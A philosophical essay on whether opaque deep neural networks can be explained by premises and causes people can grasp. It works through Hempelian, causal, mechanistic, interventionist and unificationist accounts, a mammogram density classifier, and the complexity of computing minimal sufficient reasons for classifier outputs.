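# Whether opaque neural networks can be explained by premises and causes that people can grasp

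## The argument, and what accounts of explanation require

Deep neural networks are computer programs that turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. Engineers set up a large system of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers on examples until the outputs are good, so the engineers do not write the rules the network follows. Philosophers and computer scientists call such networks opaque because the people who built one usually cannot say why it produced a given output, even though anyone with the file can read every number in it.

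The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, mention the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose first version includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm. Most philosophical accounts of explanation since the 1940s have held that explaining something means citing items such as laws, facts, causes or parts. If an output depends on millions of numbers at once, and no single number means anything, there may be no such items for a person to cite.

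### One output of one network

Suppose a doctor photographs a mole and gives the picture to a network trained to recognise skin cancer. The network returns 0.93 for "malignant". Why did it produce this output?

In one sense the answer is on file. The photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. These go to units, and a unit is a small calculation. It multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight (a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple bent function, for instance one that replaces every negative sum with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ computes

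*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is the constant and *f* is the bent function. The result, *a*, is the unit's activation for this photograph. Units stand in layers, the activations of one layer serve as the inputs of the next, and the last layer delivers the 0.93. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

Without the bend in *f*, which engineers call a non-linearity, the whole stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and anyone could read off how much each pixel added to the output. The bend can prevent this even in a single unit. For example, a unit might have two inputs of 1, two weights of 1 and a constant of −1, with an *f* that replaces negative sums with zero. Its output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Setting either weight to zero lowers the output to 0. Setting both to zero also lowers it to 0, although a purely linear unit would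 output −1. Because removing one weight has the same effect as removing both, the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the output is due to each. A deep network contains a great many such dependences, stacked layer upon layer.

In supervised learning, which Beisbart and Räz describe as the dominant method, engineers start from arbitrary weights and supply examples with the correct labels. The training procedure compares each output with its label, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, adjusts all the weights a little, and repeats this many times. Nobody assigns a role to any particular weight, so knowing all the parameters is not enough to understand the network's behaviour. Beisbart and Räz explain that scientists cannot easily match the activity of the units to features that people recognise in the data. Redoing the calculation by hand would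 not help either. If a network performs a billion multiplications for one output, a person doing one a second, day and night, would need nearly 32 years.

### What needs explaining, and what explains it

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) find that every account they consider has an explanans, an explanandum and some process that connects the two, such as a deduction. In the example, the explanandum is the value 0.93 for this one photograph. It could instead have been something more general, such as the network's tendency to rate moles with ragged borders as malignant. A good explanans for that tendency may be a poor one for the single output.

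Citing an explanans requires individuation, which means picking out its items so that one can name, check and credit each separately. "The ragged border raised the score, and the patient's age played no part" individuates two candidate items and credits one. The full list of weights also individuates items, since each weight has its own place in the file. But in the two-weight unit above, one can easily name each weight and still cannot credit it with a share of the output.

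"Why is this mole malignant?" resembles the doctor's question but has a different explanandum, a fact about skin. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, warn that authors often treat both questions within a single paper, and that "model" may mean the network, as a model of the disease, or a simpler program that serves as a model of the network. Answering one question may not help answer the other at all. If the network had responded to a ruler that doctors lay beside suspicious moles, that would explain the 0.93 but nothing about cancer. Conversely, a dermatologist could explain the malignancy without knowing how the network arrived at its score. The argument from opacity is primarily about explaining the network. Whether an opaque network can explain something in the world is a further question, because the answer also depends on how the network relates to that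 world.

### Five accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological account in 1948. On this account, we explain something by deducing it from true premises that include a law of nature, and the deduction must fail without the law. The premises are laws and particular circumstances, and the account sets no limit on their number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives this example. All gases expand when heated under constant pressure; this sample of gas was heated under constant pressure; therefore it expanded. Hempel contrasted this with the generalisation that every member of a certain school board in 1964 is bald, which is true but not a law. We can deduce from it that a particular member is bald, but the deduction doesn't explain why.

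Hempel added an inductive-statistical variant for events that laws make only probable. For example, a patient with a streptococcus infection recovers after taking penicillin. The premises are that the patient took penicillin and that patients with this infection who take it very probably recover. These premises do not guarantee the recovery, and Hempel counted the explanation as good to the extent that they make it likely. The items are again premises, and there may be any number of them.

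A sound deduction can include irrelevant premises, however. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. We can deduce that he will not become pregnant from the fact that he takes the pills and the true generalisation that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills do not explain the result. Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*). Excluding them is a weaker requirement than brevity, because it removes only what makes no difference. If a million items all make a difference, it removes none of them.

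The 1984 version of Salmon's own causal-mechanical account drops the deduction. To explain an event is to show the physical causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process is one that can transmit a mark. A scratch on a billiard ball travels with the ball, for example, whereas a change to the edge of a shadow does not travel with the shadow. An interaction is a meeting of two processes that alters both. So one explains why a billiard ball rolled into the pocket by tracing the paths of the two balls up to their collision and the path of the struck ball after it. The items in such an explanation are processes and interactions. Salmon required only some of those that led to the event, and he set no maximum. Christopher Hitchcock objected in 1995 that such tracing does not show which property of a process matters, since the ball carries chalk from the cue as well as momentum.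 The same objection applies to computers. One could give a detailed causal history of the 0.93 by tracing every current through the chip that ran the skin-cancer network, without learning which features of that activity made the score high.

Philosophers of biology developed the mechanistic account largely to describe how biologists explain things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many of them now accept, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. Its example is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb the infrared, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. Carl Craver and David Kaplan insist that a mechanistic explanation must reveal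 some details of the mechanism, but they don't specify how many, and they deny having claimed that more details always make an explanation better.

On the interventionist account, which James Woodward developed in a 2003 book, explaining something means showing how it would change if one changed something else. The lamp is on because the switch is down; had someone flipped the switch, the lamp would be off. The items in an explanation are the things one could change, such as the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* offer a similar rough schema, on which S explains D if both occurred, D would not have occurred without S, and S has some chance of bringing about D on other occasions. The schema fails when there is a back-up cause. If a second switch would have kept the lamp on, flipping the first would have changed nothing, even though the first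 was keeping the lamp on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, many true claims about single causes count as explanatory because they answer "w-questions", which ask what would have happened had things been different. An explanation can therefore cite a single item, but the account sets no upper limit.

Only the unificationist account makes fewness part of what explanation is. Philip Kitcher held that to explain is to derive many facts from few patterns of argument, and the stricter the patterns the better. For example, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, or derive it from how the pole was made and what has happened to it since. The second pattern also covers the sizes of mountains, stars and organisms, including things that cast no shadow, so a body of knowledge that contains it gains nothing by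 adding the first. Kitcher's account requires the patterns to be few, but a single pattern can have enormously long instances. One very strict pattern, "multiply, add, apply a nonlinear function, pass the result on", is enough to derive every output of every ordinary neural network. This does little for unification, because Kitcher's aim was to reduce the number of facts that we must accept as ultimate, and each derivation takes all the network's weights as given.

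### The argument in five steps

With these accounts in place the argument from opacity runs as follows.

1. An explanation consists of items that one can individuate.
2. People can grasp only a limited number of items.
3. A network's output depends jointly on a very large number of weights.
4. No faithful redescription of the network uses fewer items that are also meaningful to people.
5. So no explanation of these kinds is open to people.

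The conclusion is about what people can grasp, so it allows for an explanation that exists but that nobody can understand. Erasmus and colleagues defend roughly that position when they argue that complexity makes explanations harder to understand but doesn't make anything less explainable. The first step is a fair summary of the five accounts. Hardly anyone will dispute the second, though it is much less clear where the limit lies once people have paper, diagrams and years of study. The third is almost a matter of arithmetic, except that for any one photograph many units may be at zero, so that a good part of the weights make no difference.

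The conclusion does not follow from these three steps, as the example of a gas shows. A mole of gas (the chemist's unit of quantity) has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, far more than any network has weights. Its pressure depends on all of them jointly, and nobody could trace their collisions. Yet physicists explain the pressure using temperature, volume and a few general assumptions about how molecular speeds are distributed. Their explanation also conveys that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on twentieth-century theories points out that a complete record of the molecules' paths would leave this out.

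The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. The gas example shows that a system with an astronomical number of parts sometimes has a short, meaningful redescription, but it doesn't guarantee that the skin-cancer network has one. Gas molecules are interchangeable and their individual differences average out, whereas training has given each weight its own value, and shuffling the weights would normally ruin the network. Someone who rejects the fourth step needs to identify the network's counterpart of temperature, or at least give some reason to expect one.

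The step is also vague, because faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes, comes in degrees. If a faithful redescription must reproduce every output exactly, the step is probably true of most large networks but uninformative, since few explanations in engineering would meet that standard. The step is false if a loose match is enough, because "it rates dark moles as malignant" is short and meaningful and would be right a fair part of the time. The interesting version requires a match somewhere between these two, and anyone who asserts or denies it should say how much error they would tolerate, and over which inputs.

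The "no" in "no faithful redescription" can be read in three ways. The strongest reading is that such a redescription is impossible in principle. Andrés Páez comes close to this view. He holds that explanation is factive, meaning that everything in the explanans must be true. But the simplified models that people use to explain networks are only coarse approximations, as Newtonian physics is when an engineer uses it to explain why a bridge collapsed. As Knoks and Raleigh report, he concludes that machine learning cannot meet the factivity condition even in principle, and he recommends aiming for a kind of understanding that does not require it. A more modest reading is that a redescription may exist but people cannot in practice find it or survey it. The most modest is that nobody can produce one with present methods. Beisbart and Räz's remark on units and features supports at most roughly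 this last claim.

A failed search for a redescription supports the reading about present methods, but only slightly supports the others. Finding a short, meaningful and true redescription of a single network would refute the claim that this is impossible for networks as such, though it might still be impossible for larger networks or harder tasks. Establishing the strong reading would require a proof, or a general reason why training must produce computations that have no shorter description. Páez's argument supplies neither, as far as one can tell from Knoks and Raleigh's account of it. It starts from the fact that the approximations we have are false, which does not rule out a description that is both simple and true. Knoks and Raleigh see no reason in principle why a simplified model could not give some genuine understanding, but they worry that with a network we often cannot tell what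 the simplification has left out.

### Four demands on the items

The argument does not distinguish between four demands on the items of an explanation: that they be separable, few, meaningful to people, and the only right set. An explanation can meet some of these but not others, and the five accounts do not support all four demands equally.

Interventionists and some mechanists are the most committed to separability. In a 2002 paper, Woodward required that the generalisation governing each component be changeable without disturbing how the other components work. Stuart Glennan had already set a stronger condition in 1996, that it be possible in principle to take a part out of its mechanism and study it in another setting. Later mechanists dropped such conditions from the minimal definition of a mechanism. The deductive-nomological account requires premises that can be stated separately,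 but it does not require dividing the conclusion among them.

Of the accounts surveyed, only Kitcher's requires fewness, and only of patterns. Otherwise, the requirement enters at the second step of the argument, from the limits of the audience. The demand for meaning has a similar source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists intelligibility among the norms of mechanistic explanation, which means that a model ought to produce understanding in people with the relevant background knowledge. It notes that Hempel's account does not require anyone to understand the explanans. Background knowledge matters because an item that means nothing to a patient may mean a great deal to a dermatologist.

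The argument never states the fourth demand, which is that only one division of the network into parts can be right. Suppose that two quite different sets of parts, both short and meaningful, reproduce what a network does. Does either explain the output? Mechanists usually require an account of how a mechanism actually works, not just how it might work, which suggests one right answer. Kitcher too spoke of *the* set of patterns that best unifies what scientists believe at a given time. But mechanists also accept that the right division into parts depends on which phenomenon one wants to explain, so two divisions compete, and the demand applies, only when they are meant to explain the same phenomenon.

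### Opacity and decomposability

The word "opaque" entered this debate from the philosophy of computer simulation, chiefly through the work of Paul Humphreys. His paper *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) replied to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if it has at least one "epistemically relevant" element that the person does not know at that time. A program is opaque in this sense to a student who has not yet read it. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all such elements, as with a computation too fast and complex for any human to follow.

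Whether a network is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense depends on which steps count as "epistemically relevant". Humphreys remarked that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count. If each multiplication in the skin-cancer network is relevant, the network is essentially opaque to us. Beisbart and Räz apply the notion in this way, both to training and to the computation of an output from a given input. But if someone found a faithful description at a higher level, the single multiplications might cease to be relevant, just as the paths of single molecules are irrelevant to most questions about a gas. Humphreys quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which someone would still have to recognise turbulence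 or temperature. Humphreys also granted that if mathematicians found exact solutions for models that now need simulation, the opacity between model and application would disappear. So his definition does not settle the fourth step of the argument, because a network can be opaque to people who lack a higher-level description even if there is one to find.

Philosophers also disagree about where opacity comes from. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines it as an inability to survey the steps of a process soon enough to help whoever must decide, and leaves open whether the cause is physical or a matter of what people find worth paying for. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including in machine learning, does not arise from the limits of the person. If he is right, being cleverer or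 more patient would not help someone reading the weights overcome that opacity.

Greif, a philosopher at Warsaw University of Technology, quotes an earlier book by Humphreys (2004), which describes transparency, the opposite of opacity, as the ability to decompose what happens between inputs and outputs "into modular steps". This ties opacity to an idea in Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), which calls a system nearly decomposable if its components interact more strongly within themselves than with one another. The pieces of a car's gearbox act on each other constantly and on the radio hardly at all, so a mechanic can study the gearbox by itself and make only small errors. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, so separability is too.

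William Bechtel and Robert Richardson turned the idea into an account of how scientists find mechanisms in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Researchers first assume that they can break what a system does into simpler operations (decomposition), and then that they can assign each operation to a part (localization). These working assumptions can fail. Components may be spread across a system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts localization among the heuristics that scientists sometimes have to abandon. Localization could fail for neural networks because a single property of the input may show up in the activations of many units, each of which also responds to other things.

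Simon argued that evolution should favour systems built from stable parts, and he illustrated this with two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds watches from stable sub-assemblies and loses only a little work each time, while the other must start the whole watch again and finishes far fewer. It is doubtful how far this argument applies to trained networks, because the usual training procedure adjusts all the weights together and does not lose unfinished work as the second watchmaker does. The task or the design of the layers may still favour modular structure, but researchers can find out whether a particular network has it only by trying to take that network apart.

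## A breast-density classifier: can weights or pixels serve as premises?

It may be possible to explain an output without taking the network apart. Hempel's deductive-nomological account sets no limit on the number of premises, so a complete list of the weights might serve as the premises. Erasmus and colleagues defend this idea using a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital developed to judge breast density from mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Dense tissue is itself a risk factor for breast cancer. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, networks like this one are already explainable and will remain so however large they become.

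### The network and its eleven million premises

The researchers randomly selected 58,894 mammograms of 39,272 women, made between January 2009 and May 2011, and used 41,479 for training and 8,977 for testing. Radiologists sort breast tissue into four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense). In testing, the network's category matched the expert's 77% of the time, or 87% when the only categories were dense and non-dense. After the hospital began to use the network, the figures were 90% and 94%. All four figures measure agreement with experts, so they don't show how often the network and the expert were both wrong.

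The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images, with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolutional, meaning each slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The last layer turns the results into one score per category, and the network picks the category with the highest score.

Erasmus and colleagues hold that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis and argue for it separately for each account of explanation. Suppose someone explains why a steel bearing moved across a table by citing a nearby magnet and the law that magnetic fields attract iron-bearing metals. They could replace that law with several more detailed laws, about induced force and motion, which together entail it. The deduction would be longer and harder to follow, but it would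 still be valid and contain laws, so it would still be a deductive-nomological explanation. Likewise, an extra statistical premise may change how probable the phenomenon is, but the explanation is still an inference from statistical laws, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. In their view, complexity can damage understanding, which depends on the audience as well as on the explanation.

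For one mammogram, the premises of the deduction are the connections between the layers, the value of every weight and pixel, and the rule that an image goes into the category with the highest score. The conclusion is that the network classifies this image as, say, dense. Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value as a premise. It should not be one, since a deduction that has its conclusion among its premises is valid but explains nothing.

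The standard ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, has about 11.7 million adjustable numbers, each of which would be a premise. A version with four categories has a smaller last layer and needs about 11.2 million. Reading them at one a second would take about 130 days without a break, or roughly a year and a half of eight-hour working days. A person could therefore read all the premises, but drawing the conclusion takes much more work, because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions. The standard design takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer alone applies 9,408 weights at 12,544 positions each. Those 118 million multiplications would take nearly four years at one a second, and 17 layers would remain.

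Some of the premises may also be irrelevant. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse, as when someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had hexed it, but they say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. That seems too hasty when the explanation is of a single output. A weight that multiplies only zeros while the network processes this mammogram is as irrelevant to the output as the hex is to the salt dissolving. Removing such weights from the premises would shorten and improve the explanation, but we would first have to run the network on the image to find them.

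### Are the weights laws, and can anyone check them?

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, answers that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since something always did, and false if the thesis means that somebody can always give a true description of what produced it. Erasmus and colleagues reject the trivial reading and say they are concerned with the explanations scientists give. So the dispute is about whether a true description of the right form is available for the mammogram network.

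One of Páez's objections is that the weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to have a general form and denied that a finite conjunction of singular statements could be one. "Weight number 4,017,226 is 0.03" is a statement about a single number, and joining eleven million such statements with "and" does not produce a law. Páez is right about this, and his objection applies to Erasmus and colleagues, who count the weights among their law-like premises.

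The weights could instead go among the particular circumstances. When astronomers deduce where Mars will be next month, they combine the law of gravitation with the masses and positions of particular bodies, and the masses don't have to be laws. For the classifier, the general premise would then be the rule by which every unit computes its activation from its inputs. If that rule is about numbers, it is mathematics, and the deduction lacks the law of nature that Hempel's account requires. If it is about the hospital's computer, it is a generalisation about how a machine behaves when it works properly, and it depends on physical laws. Someone strict about laws could reject that generalisation too, but would then have to reject most explanations in engineering.

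Páez adds that even someone who could see all the weights would not know how to interpret them in terms of the original input, because the network is nonlinear. This is true and important, but it does not count against the thesis, because Erasmus and colleagues already concede that the deduction is hard to understand.

Páez's other main objection is that everything in a deductive-nomological explanation must be true, and nobody can verify which weights a network is using. He appeals to the identifiability problem. For example, if a middle layer has 64 interchangeable units, swapping any two of them along with all their weights leaves every output the same. The units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and no amount of training data could tell us which ordering the network has. Páez concludes that we cannot establish which of the many equivalent models produced the output, so we cannot write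 a true explanation of it.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The identifiability problem limits what we can infer about the weights from data, but we don't have to infer them. The developers can read them in the file, and so can anyone else if the developers publish it, as many do. A vast number of other sets of weights could work equally well, but we can still see which set the network uses. The objection has more force for a patient, or for a hospital that sends images to a company's server and gets only categories back. They cannot check the premises because the company withholds the weights, a policy that a court or a regulator could change.

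Erasmus and colleagues use the inductive-statistical account to explain the network's accuracy, citing the training procedure and the mammograms used in training, whereas Páez wants an explanation of individual predictions. He objects that Hempel designed the account for individual events, and that a network's reliability doesn't explain how it reached a particular prediction. Knowing that a cat detector nearly always recognises cats gives us reason to expect the right answer for this cat, but it doesn't explain why the detector gave that answer. The objection succeeds for the doctor's question about a single image, but an account of the training may be enough for someone who asks why the network does well on mammograms in general.

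### Causes, or only mathematics?

Erasmus and colleagues also offer a causal-mechanical explanation, in which the processing in each layer is a causal process and the signals between units are causal interactions. Páez replies that this is only an analogy, because units pass numbers to one another, while Salmon's account requires a physical process that can carry a mark. Real causal processes do occur in the computer chip, but Páez sees no way to match them to the mathematical operations. He cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program involves a different set of physical elements.

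Whether this objection works depends on what is being explained. A function assigns the category "dense" to a certain list of pixel values, and nothing causes it to do so, just as nothing causes seven to be prime. But a hospital screen showing "dense" one afternoon is an event with causes. Páez is right that numbers don't cause anything, but the computer stores each weight as a physical state of its memory, and if a fault changed enough of those states, the screen would show something else. Programmers match stored states to a program's variables whenever they debug. It doesn't matter much that another run would use other transistors, since a gas also reaches the same pressure by different molecular paths each time.

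The mechanistic account raises a similar issue. Erasmus and colleagues treat the units and layers as the parts of the mechanism, and signalling as their activity. They set aside the worry that complex networks might not be decomposable, because one can describe a network in terms of these parts. Such a description meets the minimal definition of a mechanism, but it doesn't show that the parts do separable jobs, which is what people who worry about decomposability usually want to know. We can't learn from a list of all the units in the mammogram network whether some respond to dense tissue and others to, say, the edge of the breast. Erasmus and colleagues allow that there may be higher-level mechanisms that are easier to understand, but their thesis doesn't require any.

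In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman accepts that a network is an abstract object but tries to keep most of the causal account of explanation. He argues that software is a specification that can run on many machines and shouldn't be identified with any one of them, so strictly speaking nothing inside a network causes anything. But the output still depends on the input, in the sense that it could have been different if the input had been. He removes the word "cause" from the four conditions that Woodward's interventionist account places on an intervention, and finds that changes to a network can satisfy all of them. For example, a change to the mammogram affects the category only through the function the network computes. On this proposal, explaining the output means showing how it depends on the pixels, the weights or the training data, much as some explanations in mathematics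 show what a result depends on.

This leads to two difficulties. One is that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so it's unclear what "if 2 + 2 had been 5" could mean. Buijsman borrows an answer from Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley, who allow impossible worlds as well as possible ones when they ask what would have been the case. We don't need impossible worlds for most questions about networks. For example, we can find out what the network would have done with a different mammogram by running it on one.

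The other difficulty is explaining why the pixels explain the category and not the other way round, since we can often calculate in both directions. Suppose a mother divides 23 strawberries among three children, so that each gets seven and two are left over. We can calculate the shares from the total, but we can also calculate the total from the shares and the remainder. Similarly, some search methods start from a network's desired output and find the nearest input that would have produced it. Buijsman answers that a program has an order. In any run, the computer must have the pixels before it can work out the category, and changing the category afterwards would not alter the image.

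That answer seems right, but as he more or less acknowledges, it bases the direction of explanation on the order in which causes operate when the network actually runs. For single outputs, his view and a causal account of the hospital's computer would therefore accept nearly the same explanations. Much of the disagreement with Erasmus and colleagues is about whether "the network" means the function or the machine that computes it.

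The mathematical view does help explain more general facts. Buijsman discusses a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about tests that estimate risk. Suppose that more women than men carry a certain disease. Apart from special cases, any test for it must then have at least one of three faults: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, it gives healthy people of one sex a higher average risk, or it gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk. This explains, without citing any weights, why a network that meets one standard of fairness fails another. Anyone can understand the theorem's few premises. However, the theorem explains something that all such tests have in common, so a radiologist cannot use it to explain why a particular mammogram was classified as dense.

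### Millions of premises for one narrow task

Kitcher's unificationist account gives the least support to treating a deduction from all the weights as an explanation. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that the indefeasibility thesis holds for the accounts that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but points out that they omit Kitcher's. Kitcher wanted a few strict patterns to cover a wide range of phenomena. Newton's mechanics does this well, since a few equations cover the planets, projectiles and the tides, and strict rules govern what may replace each letter. The mammogram network is strict, because only pixel values may go into its first layer, but it covers only breast images. The deduction also has a huge number of premises, because Prasetya counts the information about every weight and connection as a separate one. He dismisses as gerrymandering any attempt to join them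 all with "and" and call the result one premise.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies poorly is still an explanation, only a less impressive one. It belongs to some set of derivations that unifies our beliefs at least to a degree, and they think this should satisfy a unificationist. Kitcher could hardly accept this, because the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow also belongs to a less unifying set, and it would then count as an explanation of the height.

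Erasmus and Brunet's other reply is stronger. They argue that unification is a property of theories, so we should ask whether theories about networks unify, not whether one derivation does. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights little by little to reduce the error, figures in the analysis of many networks. The ResNet-18 design can be used for many tasks besides classifying mammograms. Methods for making networks easier to understand, such as approximating a network with a decision tree, also apply widely. But even if a pattern covered every network, we would still have to take some eleven million weights as given in this derivation.

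Prasetya allows that the weights might follow from a smaller set of principles. The obvious candidates are the starting values, the labelled images and the training procedure, including its random choices, since together they determine the weights. But this set is larger than the set of weights, because even at 224 by 224 pixels, the 41,479 training images contain about 2.1 billion pixel values, more than 180 for every weight. So Prasetya's verdict holds for this derivation, though that doesn't rule out another explanation of the network that unifies.

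### Input values as premises

All of these deductions include the weights. We could instead take the network as given and cite facts about the input. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. The editor might tell an author that the program rejected the paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else in the paper could have changed this. Such an explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any value would break the guarantee.

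Sufficient reasons fit the deductive pattern well. For example, the program rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font below 11 points; this paper has both; therefore the program rejected it. The weights are no longer among the premises. They are part of the evidence for the general premise, much as facts about molecules support the gas laws without appearing in every explanation that uses them. The general premise covers only one program, so a strict Hempelian may still deny that it is a law. But it has only two conditions, and the paper's author can understand and check both.

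A small example shows what can go wrong. Take a unit with 21 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Every weight is 1, the constant is −11, and the unit outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. In other words, it outputs 1 if at least 11 of its inputs are 1. Suppose that all 21 are 1. Any 11 of them guarantee the output, because the sum reaches zero even if the other ten change to 0. Ten are not enough, because the other eleven might all change to 0. So each minimal reason has exactly 11 items, and the number of such reasons is the number of ways to choose 11 things from 21:

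21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716

Each input appears in 184,756 of these reasons, slightly more than half, and none appears in all of them. Flipping any single input to 0 leaves twenty 1s, so the output doesn't change. Changing it takes eleven flips. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

Each of the 352,716 reasons is short, and we can state and check its items one by one, but none is the only right one. If somebody says that the unit fired because inputs 1 to 11 were on, that is true, but inputs 11 to 21 would have been enough too, and there are no grounds for crediting one group over the other. A better explanation is that 21 inputs were on and 11 would have been enough. It cites only the number of inputs that are on, much as temperature describes a gas without singling out any molecule. So even when we cannot divide the credit among the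 inputs, a short and meaningful explanation may exist at another level.

The number of minimal reasons also depends on the input values. If exactly 11 of the 21 inputs are 1, there is only one minimal reason, and flipping any of those 11 changes the output. If 12 are 1, there are 12 minimal reasons, and no single flip changes the output. For other input values, the same unit can have hundreds of thousands of minimal reasons.

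All minimal reasons in this unit have the same size, but in other classifiers they can differ. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with three inputs in which the second and third together guarantee the output. Neither does so alone, so we can't drop either one, and the pair is a minimal reason. But the first input guarantees the output by itself, so the smallest reason has one item.

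### How hard it is to find the smallest reason

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is, in the worst case, for a computer to decide whether an output has a sufficient reason with at most *k* items. This is easy for a single threshold unit like the one above. The computer ranks the inputs by how strongly each pushes towards the actual output, then checks whether the top *k* suffice when all the others push the opposite way. With 21 equal weights the ranking is a tie, so the computer finds a smallest reason at once, but which one it finds is arbitrary.

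For decision trees, which classify a case by a series of tests, the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method of finding one stays fast as the trees grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For networks with several layers, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which they believe is harder still. Even if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step, it would still have to do a search of the NP kind. Barceló and colleagues proved this for inputs that are 0 or 1, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended it to discrete and continuous inputs generally.

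Finding the smallest sufficient reason is already hard for decision trees, which people often hold up as the model of a transparent system, so this difficulty can't be what makes a network opaque. The more telling difference is in checking a proposed reason. This is quick for trees but coNP-complete for networks, because one has to establish that no way of filling in the remaining inputs would change the answer. For an image of 784 black or white pixels with 100 of them fixed, there are about 10²⁰⁶ ways to fill in the rest. The tests on a tree's path to its answer also form a sufficient reason that anyone can read off, though it may not be the smallest, whereas a network's calculation leaves no such record.

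These results are about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier than the worst one of its size. Barceló and colleagues also do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability. For the argument from opacity, the results mean that we should not expect a fast general method for finding the shortest explanations of this kind. They do not show that the explanations are long, or that people could not grasp one if somebody found it.

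### Reasons for image classifiers

Researchers who compute sufficient reasons for image classifiers usually weaken the guarantee so that it covers only small changes to pixels outside the reason. Verifiers, programs that prove claims about every input in a given range, can then check it. VeriX+, an earlier method, goes through the pixels in some order, singly or in batches, and checks whether the category would stay the same if these pixels could vary along with those already freed. It adds to the reason any pixels that would break the guarantee. Applied one input at a time to the 21-input unit, such a procedure would free the first ten inputs and keep the last eleven, so the order alone would determine which of the 352,716 reasons it produced.

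Boumazouza and colleagues designed FAME to avoid choosing an order. It calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could shift the result, and frees many pixels together if their combined effect cannot change the category. Testing each pixel separately would not be enough, because changing two pixels together may change the category even when changing either one alone does not. VeriX+ can then remove any pixels that FAME kept unnecessarily.

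They tested both methods on four small networks, two for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two for traffic signs (GTSRB). In the fully connected networks, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The table gives the average number of inputs in a reason and the time needed to find that reason.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 224 (14 s) |
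| Digits, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (138 s) |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the improvements in size as consistent, but for the fully connected traffic-sign network the reasons became slightly longer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the reasons in the right-hand column cover about 29% and 14% of the image. A list of 114 pixel values is far shorter than a list of millions of weights, but still far too long to keep in mind. However, people would look at the pixels rather than read them as a list. If the pixels lie together, a viewer can see them at a glance as one item, such as the top stroke of a 7, even though the verifier handled each pixel separately. The number of pixels doesn't show whether they form something recognisable.

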